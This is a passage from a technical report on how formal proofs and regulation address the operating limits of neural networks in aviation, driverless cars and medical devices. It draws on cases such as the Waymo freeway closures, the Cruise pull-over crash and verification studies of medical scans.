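- If the onboard computer or its software changes, the developer has to work out which evidence needs renewing.

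The applicant must also define the ODD and, according to Stefani et al. (2026), demonstrate that it is complete. Werner and colleagues object that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to derive an ODD for the network from assumptions about the whole system. This gap is serious because a proof doesn't cover conditions that the developer forgot to declare.

Under Issue 02 of the guidance, the system should also monitor whether its inputs are within the boundaries where its performance is assured, and inform the user when they aren't. If the remaining risk is too high, the applicant has to add protection, such as a conventional backup system. The applicant is largely free to choose the fallback.

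A warning works as a fallback only if someone can act on it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, or "advanced automation". At this level, the human may be remote or absent, so a developer would need a fallback that works without a pilot on board. The ASTM standard for run-time assurance describes one way to design one.

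EASA is also preparing binding rules. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the consultation lasted three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

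According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. A proof would answer only part of this objection, because it can establish that a network never gives a particular output but doesn't explain to a pilot why the network gave the output it did.

Both the rules and the new guidance were unfinished in September 2026, when EASA (2026) presented them as proposals to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The same paper suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including where the intended domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment.

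### The FAA and "unintended behavior"

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. An applicant proposes a function, then works out with the FAA, in an "issue paper", what evidence the function needs. The FAA's 2024 roadmap holds a system's designers and developers accountable and favours starting with low-criticality functions.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics of a trained network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency expects applicants to write requirements based on them and show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The table compares the six characteristics with the kinds of proof described in earlier sections.

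| Characteristic | Meaning | What a proof can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | A limit on the difference over a region, if the right output is known there |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Properties of the output over any set a verifier can handle |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Little without data on how often each input occurs |
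| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | Little without such data |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Local robustness or a Lipschitz constant |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Nothing directly |

Under the FAA's definition, any output outside the operational design domain (ODD) is "unintended behavior", even if it is correct. A wrong output inside the ODD is an error, but still counts as intended behaviour. EASA also wants developers to avoid unintended behaviour, but its guidance treats this mainly as a matter of robustness.

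The FAA's wording makes it clearer that if applicants have to write requirements for unintended behaviour, they can't disclaim responsibility for everything outside the ODD they declare. They could meet some of these requirements with a proof, because a verified domain may extend past the ODD. For example, a developer might prove that a network never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, even for inputs outside the ODD. A simple limit on the output would achieve the same result with much less effort.

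Proofs also suit the FAA's preference for evidence about the finished product, because a proof applies to a particular network, however it was developed. The FAA worries that the draft industry standard overemphasizes the development process.

### The cruise-level network

The most concrete American example is a small network from Collins Aerospace. It performs the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, and replaces an algorithm that requires a lot of computation. Collins deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. The function is at level D, and the pilot can always reject the suggestion.

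Collins first sent the FAA a paper that described the network's structure, purpose and operational design domain (ODD), the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The FAA did not exempt the network for being just one part of a larger piece of software.

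This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom, Darren Cofer, works at Collins. It describes approval of a means of compliance, the agreed way of showing that a product meets the rules. This approval does not establish that a neural network is safe in general, or even that every product using this network is ready to install.

Recommending an altitude avoids many of the difficulties of collision avoidance. The original algorithm can supply the right answer for any test input, much as the ACAS tables do for a Safety Net. The pilot can also simply ignore advice that looks wrong. If the aircraft meets air much warmer than the ODD allows and the network recommends an altitude that is too high, a pilot who doesn't notice will probably waste fuel. A collision-avoidance network with the same quality of evidence would be a much greater risk, because its pilot may have only seconds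 to recognise bad advice.

### What proofs may count towards

EASA and Collins examined the role of proofs in certification in their joint ForMuLA project. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help developers assess a network's stability, robustness and whether it behaves as intended, which are all objectives in the concept paper. The project used formal methods alongside statistical methods, which also helped assess data quality.

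The test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, which ground crews use to plan maintenance. Proving an open-loop property comes closer to establishing safety here than in collision avoidance, because the estimate doesn't affect the bearing until somebody acts on it. For instance, engineers might want to prove that the predicted life never increases when the signs of wear get worse. A network with this property could still overestimate the life of every bearing.

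So a proof may support several parts of an application without being sufficient for the whole. It is less useful for the generalisation bounds that EASA requires, because generalisation depends on how often different inputs occur. EASA's later research project, MLEAP, studied practical methods for establishing these bounds and for showing that data are complete and representative.

### The limit on criticality

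The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, which both regulators could recognise. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue that covers networks trained in advance on labelled examples and excludes those that continue to learn in operation. Developers can use the standard for an airborne function only if the safety assessment assigns it level C or lower. The draft sets corresponding limits for air traffic systems.

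Bezzecchi and colleagues say the working group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items. Dividing a critical system into parts doesn't avoid this restriction, because a network must meet the full requirements of the level assigned to it.

The draft also classifies sensors and other supporting hardware as random hardware, a category meant for components that fail by chance. This is reasonable for a worn-out circuit but fits the miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 less well, because that sensor was already wrong when it was installed. A proof that assumes accurate readings would therefore need support from elsewhere in the safety assessment.

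The standard has taken longer than planned. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more in August. SAE and EUROCAE then planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report for 2025, posted that month, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE has scheduled a supporting document for June 2027.

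European approvals have also been slow. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports a later forecast by EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, that a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, with continued safety assessment in service. In September 2026, EASA's overview of its AI work listed no approved product.

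A network whose wrong advice could cause a mid-air collision would very likely be above level C. Its developer couldn't use the first issue of the standard, even with a closed-loop proof covering every encounter in the ODD.

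## Driving: whether a vehicle can tell that it has left its domain

A robotaxi can recognise the border of its service area by comparing its position with a map. Recognising a lane that road workers closed an hour ago, or deciding when fog is too thick to drive in, is much harder. Some limits of a car's operational design domain (ODD) are therefore easy to check on board, while others can be checked only with the same cameras and networks that may be failing.

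On public roads, engineers who want to enforce the domain and sceptics such as Ryan and McDermid therefore disagree about whether a car that leaves the domain can recognise this while it still has room to stop.

### Proofs about driving networks

Researchers have applied verifiers to several parts of the driving task. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report on five benchmarks for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition.

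| Task | What may vary | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising German traffic signs | Every pixel, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Detecting objects in small photographs | Every pixel, by a limited amount | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Judging the distance to a car in a generated image | The distance and four settings of the image generator | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
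| Adaptive cruise control | Not described | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Detecting Chinese traffic signs | Two numbers, not described | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |

The German traffic-sign networks store most or all of their weights as +1 or −1 so they can run on cheap hardware. The benchmark tests local robustness around three photographs for each of three networks, at five radii per photograph, which gives 45 properties. The radii are presumably in brightness levels from 0 to 255. The tools proved none of the properties and refuted 36, so the refutations must involve at least eight of the nine photographs.

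One of the same networks classifies 96.5% of German test signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese signs, even though the test excluded types of sign that the German data lack. A car can easily detect from its position that it has crossed a border, but it could not detect this from the range of the pixel values.

The object-detection result looks much better, but the network is a cut-down version of a standard detector and its images are only 52 × 52 pixels. The property requires that at least one correct detection of the original object remain under every permitted change. A network could satisfy this and still report an object that isn't there, which could make a car brake hard for no reason.

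In the distance benchmark, one network draws a car at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the drawing. A refutation shows that the estimate can differ from the requested distance by more than the permitted amount. The drawing may be wrong, so the 12 refutations don't establish that a real car's distance estimate would be wrong.

The winning tool proved the property in 34 of the 50 cruise-control problems and refuted it in the other 16. Two other tools refuted 17, so at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised nobody, probably because of a new rule for counterexamples that violate the property only if the checker allows an error of up to 0.0001 in the network's output. Such a counterexample earns points but doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. On a car's computer, rounding could determine whether such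 a property holds.

The organisers had not received descriptions of the cruise-control and Chinese-sign benchmarks from their proposers when they wrote their report, so readers can't tell from it which driving situations the 45 proofs in those two rows cover.

Closed-loop proofs about driving are rarer. The stopping car in Akinwande et al. and the lane-keeping system in Miao et al. exist only in simulation.

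All of these are research networks. No one appears to have published a proof about a perception or planning network in a robotaxi service or a car on sale. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, has published proofs about a set of rules for keeping a safe distance, but those proofs assume that the car already knows where other vehicles are. Incidents on public roads are therefore evidence about how cars behave when they leave their domain, but they don't show that any proof failed.

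### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them in a traffic break. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

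The failed premise was that the road ahead was open to traffic. The public accounts don't establish whether the software missed the signs of a closure or recognised them and routed the cars through anyway. Either way, the cars did not treat the closure as a reason to stay out. When the patrol cars deliberately blocked the way, the software responded as if they were slow traffic to overtake.

Three cars made the same mistake on the same day, which is unsurprising if they ran the same software. One gap in a robotaxi fleet's perception or planning can send every car that arrives into the same closure, whereas a human driver who enters it by mistake may be the only one among thousands to do so.

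Waymo had also known for more than five months that its cars could leave their domain in this way, and had already tried to fix the problem. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV noted that cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide after the May incidents too, and began to bring them back in late July. It recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

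The November order covers Waymo's driverless permits for both commercial deployment and testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets. It had freeway service in five of the 13 areas where it operates (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Tests with a specialist behind the wheel continue.

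In effect, the DMV replaced a limit that the cars could not reliably recognise with one that they can. A car can identify a freeway from its map without having to interpret cones. But the order also rules out all the freeway driving that the cars handled well, and they can still encounter construction on ordinary streets, where Waymo says it still provides more than half a million rides a week.

Waymo's safety statistics don't establish whether its vehicles can tell that they have left their domain. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but an average can hide poor behaviour in a rare situation. Bryan Reimer of MIT also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles.

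### Cruise and the pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. According to the DMV's suspension order, it moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

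Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed with the federal regulator a month later. The software had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of traffic. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have stayed where it was.

The car's fallback relied on its description of the crash, which was wrong. An ordinary monitor would have worked here, since the car detected that something had gone wrong and promptly started the fallback. Pulling over would have been a sensible response to the crash the software described. But it is safe only if nobody is under or directly beside the car, and the software had no reliable way to establish that.

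The car had probably not left its ODD. It was on a city street at night, where Cruise had permission to operate, and collisions with pedestrians are a foreseeable part of city driving. But a proof that the car always pulls over after a side impact would have held in this case, because it would have taken the car's classification of the collision as an input.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate. Engineers would have had a better chance of finding the fault by asking, for each kind of crash, what the fallback would do if the classification were wrong.

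The recall covered 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after such a crash. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty because its early crash reports had left out the dragging. Such an omission prevents a regulator that relies on the company's reports from responding to the failed fallback.

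### Tesla and reduced visibility

In the third case, a human driver must supervise the system. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after four crashes in poor visibility. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars at the time, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*).

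NHTSA's investigation has since grown. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site Electrek, describes an engineering analysis numbered EA26002, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one fatal and one with an injury. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view in these crashes.

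Tesla's system assumes that the camera images contain enough information to drive by, and that assumption is in doubt. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the software recognised that they didn't, or whether it did so early enough. The system has a warning for degraded conditions, but in 2024 Tesla changed the warning's colour from red to yellow and removed its sound, a change that is part of the investigation. The warning is most of the system's fallback, since the system relies on the driver to take over.

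The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in glare, fog or dust. They do show why a supervising driver is an imperfect backup for a camera. Fog and low sun impair human eyes too, and a driver who sees the car drive properly in light haze may not notice when it no longer can.

NHTSA has also demanded material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla has until 12 August 2026 to answer and could be fined up to $27,874 a day if it doesn't. The company began removing forward radar from its cars in 2021. Elon Musk has argued that conflicting sensors confuse the system and create more risk than using a single type. That may be true for the software that plans the car's path, but it is a weaker argument against using radar in a monitor. If radar detects a lorry that the cameras don't, the car can slow down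 without first deciding which sensor is right, although too many disagreements would make it brake needlessly.

The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December 2026, judging by *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article. The article also says that a November software release changed how the cars control their speed in bad weather. That change helps only if the car recognises the bad weather.

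NHTSA opened a separate investigation of the same software in October 2025, after 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights. An ordinary traffic light is well inside any reasonable domain for city driving, so perfectly detecting when a car had left its domain would not have prevented those violations.

### Hazards without a malfunction

A broken part is not the main explanation in any of these cases. The older safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed, a subject called "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

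Under the standard, analysts look for functional insufficiencies, meaning weaknesses in the specification or in what the system can do, and for triggering conditions that turn a weakness into a hazard. A camera's limited ability to cope with glare is an insufficiency, and a low sun straight ahead is a triggering condition. Analysts also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

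ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before October 2023, a pedestrian being thrown under a car that then misclassified the crash was probably an unknown hazardous scenario for Cruise. It became known that month, and the recall addressed it.

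A proof can help with the known scenarios if someone can express them as a set of inputs. A counterexample may reveal a new hazard inside that set. But the verifier will not find a triggering condition that is missing from the model, such as police cars deliberately blocking a freeway. The standard therefore calls for developers to keep collecting evidence after the vehicles enter service.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to systems that learn from data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, show that the data suit those requirements, and build an argument that the component meets them. A proof can count as evidence in that argument, but developers still have to justify the choice of inputs that the proof covers.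 The specification also covers monitoring in operation.

Neither document sets an acceptable rate at which vehicles may leave their domain or requires a formal proof. Companies can therefore choose suitable methods, but two companies that follow both documents could still set very different limits on what their cars can handle.

### The minimal risk condition

A successful fallback brings the vehicle to what is usually called a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may stop on the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, in its lane.

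SAE's levels of driving automation determine who has to bring the car to the minimal risk condition. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's supervised system, the driver is responsible throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself within its ODD, but a driver must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, the car has to reach that condition by itself.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 car that requests a takeover normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins stopping by itself. At the highest permitted speed, 130 kilometres per hour, it travels about 360 metres in that time. For a planned exit, such as the end of a motorway, the car can make the request early. But if it runs into a fog bank, it may have to keep driving for ten seconds in conditions it wasn't designed for, or begin an emergency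 manoeuvre. A verified domain that ends where the ODD ends would therefore be too small for this system.

Stopping is also safer in some places than in others. A robotaxi that stops in a construction closure may be in the path of heavy machinery, and one that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. The Cruise car stopped immediately after the collision, then did further harm when it moved again to reach what its software treated as a better place to stop.

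### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It has two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

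Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, using a safety case, an audited safety management system and credible tests. They must also monitor vehicles in service and report problems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft avoided setting a single performance threshold. A manufacturer can therefore include a formal proof in its evidence but does not have to.

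According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the system's main duties inside its operational design domain (ODD) are to avoid collisions, obey traffic law, manage handovers to a driver and carry out a safe fallback when needed. The system therefore has to handle reaching the edge of the ODD, and a manufacturer can't declare fog to be outside the ODD and leave the car to drive on.

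The January 2026 draft also required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. This standard is vague, but it is easier to apply to the Waymo incidents than a list of conditions. A careful driver stays out of a closed lane, so an assessor would not first have to decide whether construction closures belong to the ODD.

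In one amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term, unlike the old one, doesn't imply that the car has found the safest possible state.

Reporting requirements may have a gap here. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, notes that the draft required a report when a system failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with others on the way. The Cruise crash would presumably have been reportable anyway because it injured someone. If a car stopped among construction workers without touching anyone, the incident might not be reportable, although other developers could learn from such a near miss.

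Experience with the regulation is still thin. Regulators and industry held their first workshop on applying it on 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Federal and Californian rules

The United States has no comparable approval before sale. A manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which mainly concern equipment and crash protection, and NHTSA can examine that claim afterwards. The agency can also seek a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even in a vehicle that meets every standard.

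Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of their certification the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on a judgment that certain federal safety standards don't apply to the vehicle. The audit concerns compliance with those standards, so it may reveal little about how the car recognises the limits of its domain.

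Members of the public can also start the process by petition. In September 2026, NHTSA received one alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with three video links as evidence. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant it, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). A school zone poses the same difficulty as a construction closure, on a smaller scale, because the speed limit changes with the hour while the road looks the same.

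California requires permits for driverless cars, which gives the state a quicker remedy. An applicant for a deployment permit has to declare the ODD and certify that the car can't drive itself outside it. A company can confidently certify this for a map boundary, but for weather or roadworks the certification is only as reliable as the car's ability to recognise them. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's don't need these permits, so the DMV couldn't have used the same remedy for cars in fog.

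Assembly Bill 1777 is a state law passed in 2024. From July 2026, it lets emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an incident, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The cars then don't have to recognise every exit from their domain on their own. This works well for a fire or police operation that officials have already mapped, but it can't help in the first minutes, before officials send the boundary.

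### Who acts after an exit

At Level 4, the vehicle has to act first because nobody else can act in time. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 95 feet every second, too fast for a remote worker to prevent most collisions. Reimer notes that Waymo's cars get support from remote staff when they encounter problems. But a car that doesn't recognise a problem may not request help, so remote support works best when the car has already detected that it has left its domain.

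At Level 2, the driver has to act, and the manufacturer has to make it realistic for the driver to do so. A driver who is warned half a second before a crash is still legally responsible but has almost no chance to respond.

The company is the only party that can change every car at once. After a car leaves its ODD without recognising it, the company can pause the service, narrow the ODD or correct the software. It then needs evidence that the correction works at closures the cars haven't yet met. Waymo's return to the freeways in July shows how hard that evidence is to get, since the DMV judged in November that the earlier measures had not stopped the problem.

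Regulators act last and more slowly. The DMV needed six days to restrict Waymo after the closure incident, while NHTSA's visibility investigation has lasted more than two years. Neither agency can help a car that is already in the wrong place, but both can make a company prove more before its cars return. California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

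## Medical devices: whether a guarantee carries over to new patients and equipment

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specifies the camera model. A clinic can check all these conditions before it takes a picture.

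Proofs about medical networks define their domains by limits on values such as pixel brightness or blood glucose, while a clinic knows its patients, scanner and imaging protocol. Unless someone can translate one description into the other, the clinic can't tell whether a proof covers the next patient.

### Proofs about scans

Much of this research concerns segmentation, where a network labels every point of a scan as, for example, kidney or background. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) trained a network to label kidneys using 30 patients' scans, shrunk to 32 × 32 × 32 voxels (3D pixels). They then altered three scans in three ways. Darkening turns the brightest voxels almost black. Beam hardening imitates an X-ray effect that makes the centre of a scan look too dark. A patch changes the brightness of a small block.

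The fragility for each alteration is the number of voxels whose label can change divided by the number of kidney voxels. The table shows results for one scan.

| Alteration | Fragility | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening of 1 voxel | 0.006 | 49 minutes |
| Darkening of 6 voxels | 0.03 | 4 hours |
| Darkening of 50 voxels | 0.25 | 35 hours |
| Beam hardening, centre 50 to 51 levels too dark, one layer | 0.11 | 18 hours |
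| Beam hardening, centre 50 to 150 levels too dark, several layers | No result | Out of memory |
| Patch 3 voxels wide | 0.17 | 18 hours |
| Patch 5 voxels wide | No result | Stopped after a week |

Radiographers are familiar with beam hardening, so a domain defined by it is easier to relate to clinical practice than one defined by bounded pixel noise. But the successful analysis covers a range only one brightness level wide, and no hospital could guarantee that its scanner stays within that range. Stuart and Duggirala add that networks of this size are not fully applied in clinics. They want to extend the analysis to scans of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels, which they expect to require at least a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

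Some scanner effects depend on a single number, but verifiers often let each pixel vary independently. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial from Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University, covers gamma correction, which raises each pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a power γ. If γ can be anything from 0.5 to 1, a pixel of brightness 0.25 can rise as far as 0.5, and a pixel of 0.64 as far as 0.8. Any one value of γ determines the new brightness of both pixels, but the tutorial converts the range of γ into separate limits for each. The resulting input box includes an image in which the first pixel has risen to 0.5 and the second is still 0.64, which no value of γ can produce.

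A proof over this box covers every real gamma setting, but, as with Liu's sensor data, a counterexample may be an input that could never occur. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* describes a way to avoid this for bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness, such as those from uneven coil sensitivity in MRI scans. The method adds the transformation to the network as extra operations, so the verifier varies the bias field instead of each pixel separately.

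In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam studied another change described by a single number, adding the same brightness to every pixel. They used chest X-rays and skin images of only 28 × 28 pixels. For one chest X-ray network, the verifiers reported 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts and one under independent pixel noise. The researchers conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures.

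That comparison is misleading because a brightness shift of a given size is one case of noise of that size, so a network that withstands the noise must also withstand the shift. The researchers tested shifts of 5 and 10 levels but noise of only 1 to 5 levels, which probably explains much of the difference. The proofs also start from images that the network already classifies correctly. On ordinary test images, the chest networks were right about 83% of the time and the skin networks about 70%.

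Medical signals pose the same difficulty as images. *VNN* (2023) tests networks designed to be easy to verify on brain recordings from 23 people with epilepsy and heart recordings from 14 people with at least two types of heartbeat. A doctor can find out whether a new patient has epilepsy but can't tell whether the patient's recording will fall within a small distance of one from the study.

### Guarantees from random samples

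The Vanderbilt group has handled much larger images by accepting guarantees that are probabilistic rather than certain. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues analysed a network with 14.8 million parameters that outlines the lungs in X-rays of 512 × 512 pixels, and a smaller network for scans of blood vessels in the retina. The lung analysis took an average of 5.6 minutes.

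The method starts from one stored image and a set of permitted alterations, such as dimming some of its bright pixels. It then takes four steps:

1. Draw 4,000 random alterations, run the network on each, and build a convex hull around a compressed version of the outputs.
2. Draw 8,000 more alterations and measure how far the network's outputs lie from the hull.
3. Enlarge the hull until it contains all but one of these 8,000 outputs.
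4. Count a pixel as robust if its original label has the highest score everywhere in the enlarged set.

If one in 1,000 random alterations produced an output outside the enlarged set, engineers would expect eight such outputs among 8,000 draws, and the probability of seeing at most one would be about e⁻⁸ × (1 + 8), or 0.3%. Hashemi and colleagues can therefore be 99.7% confident that at least 999 in 1,000 random alterations stay inside the set.

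*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that probabilistic guarantees suit medicine better than worst-case ones because they reflect realistic disturbances. This is convincing for sensor noise, which differs from one image to the next, but less convincing for a miscalibrated scanner. An alteration that appears in only one in 1,000 random draws could affect every patient at one hospital until someone repairs the scanner.

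In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) add the method to their group's verification program. If the program finds no violation, it gives the same verdict in its exact and probabilistic modes, although the set it checks in the probabilistic mode may omit some possible outputs. A hospital would therefore need to know which mode produced the verdict. The paper's tests include no medical network.

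The analysis takes only minutes, so a hospital could in principle repeat it for each new patient's X-ray, although a stable outline can still be wrong. *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Johnson, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) lists a more relevant aim, testing verification on scans from different laboratories and hospitals.

### Insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to coma or death, while years of high blood sugar damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. An artificial pancreas measures glucose every few minutes and sets the insulin dose automatically.

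In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan trained small networks to predict a patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead from three hours of glucose and insulin records. One network predicts the average, and two others predict lower and upper bounds that the true reading should rarely cross. An optimisation program then chooses insulin doses that keep the predicted average near its target, the lower bound at or above 70 mg/dL, and the upper bound below 210 mg/dL.

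The optimiser represents each ReLU unit exactly, using a variable for whether the unit is on or off, as exact verifiers do. The chosen dose therefore meets the limits according to the networks' predictions, but the mathematics does not ensure that the patient's body will respond as predicted. The 2018 work is a method for choosing doses rather than a proof that a dosing network is safe.

The patient data came from records of 17 people, with 40 nights each, and from a simulator with six virtual adults, who ate meals of up to 135 grams of carbohydrate. Over 2,580 simulations, glucose stayed in the normal range about 73% of the time, with hypoglycaemia in 2% of cases. In some of these simulations, a second network trained on the same records simulated the patient. If the records lacked some dangerous pattern, neither network could have learned it.

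Dutta and colleagues excluded whole nights from the training data if the patient had needed emergency carbohydrates for hypoglycaemia or if sensor readings were missing. This made the data cleaner, but it removed some of the nights when a safe controller matters most.

The FDA has accepted the simulator as a replacement for animal trials of control algorithms, which is unusual for a world model. But the simulator needs more than 40 parameters for each person, some of which may change over time, and doctors can't measure several of its internal quantities without radioactive tracers. A clinic therefore can't easily check that one of the virtual adults resembles a patient, although it can check that the patient is an adult who eats meals of ordinary size.

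Earlier work by the same group came closer to a closed-loop proof by verifying conventional controllers for specific patients, using a model that predicts a range of glucose values instead of a single one. A later study by Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Marc Breton, *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (2020), checked whether predicted glucose always falls when insulin increases. Networks trained in the standard way violated this property despite predicting accurately. The property is open-loop, but doctors can understand it without seeing the network, and it should be true of any patient.

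None of these studies verified a network used in an authorised device. Medtronic's 670G, the commercial artificial pancreas that Dutta and colleagues describe, uses a conventional control algorithm.

### What happens at another hospital

The best-known evidence that medical networks fail in new places comes from John Zech and colleagues (2018), who trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on unseen X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

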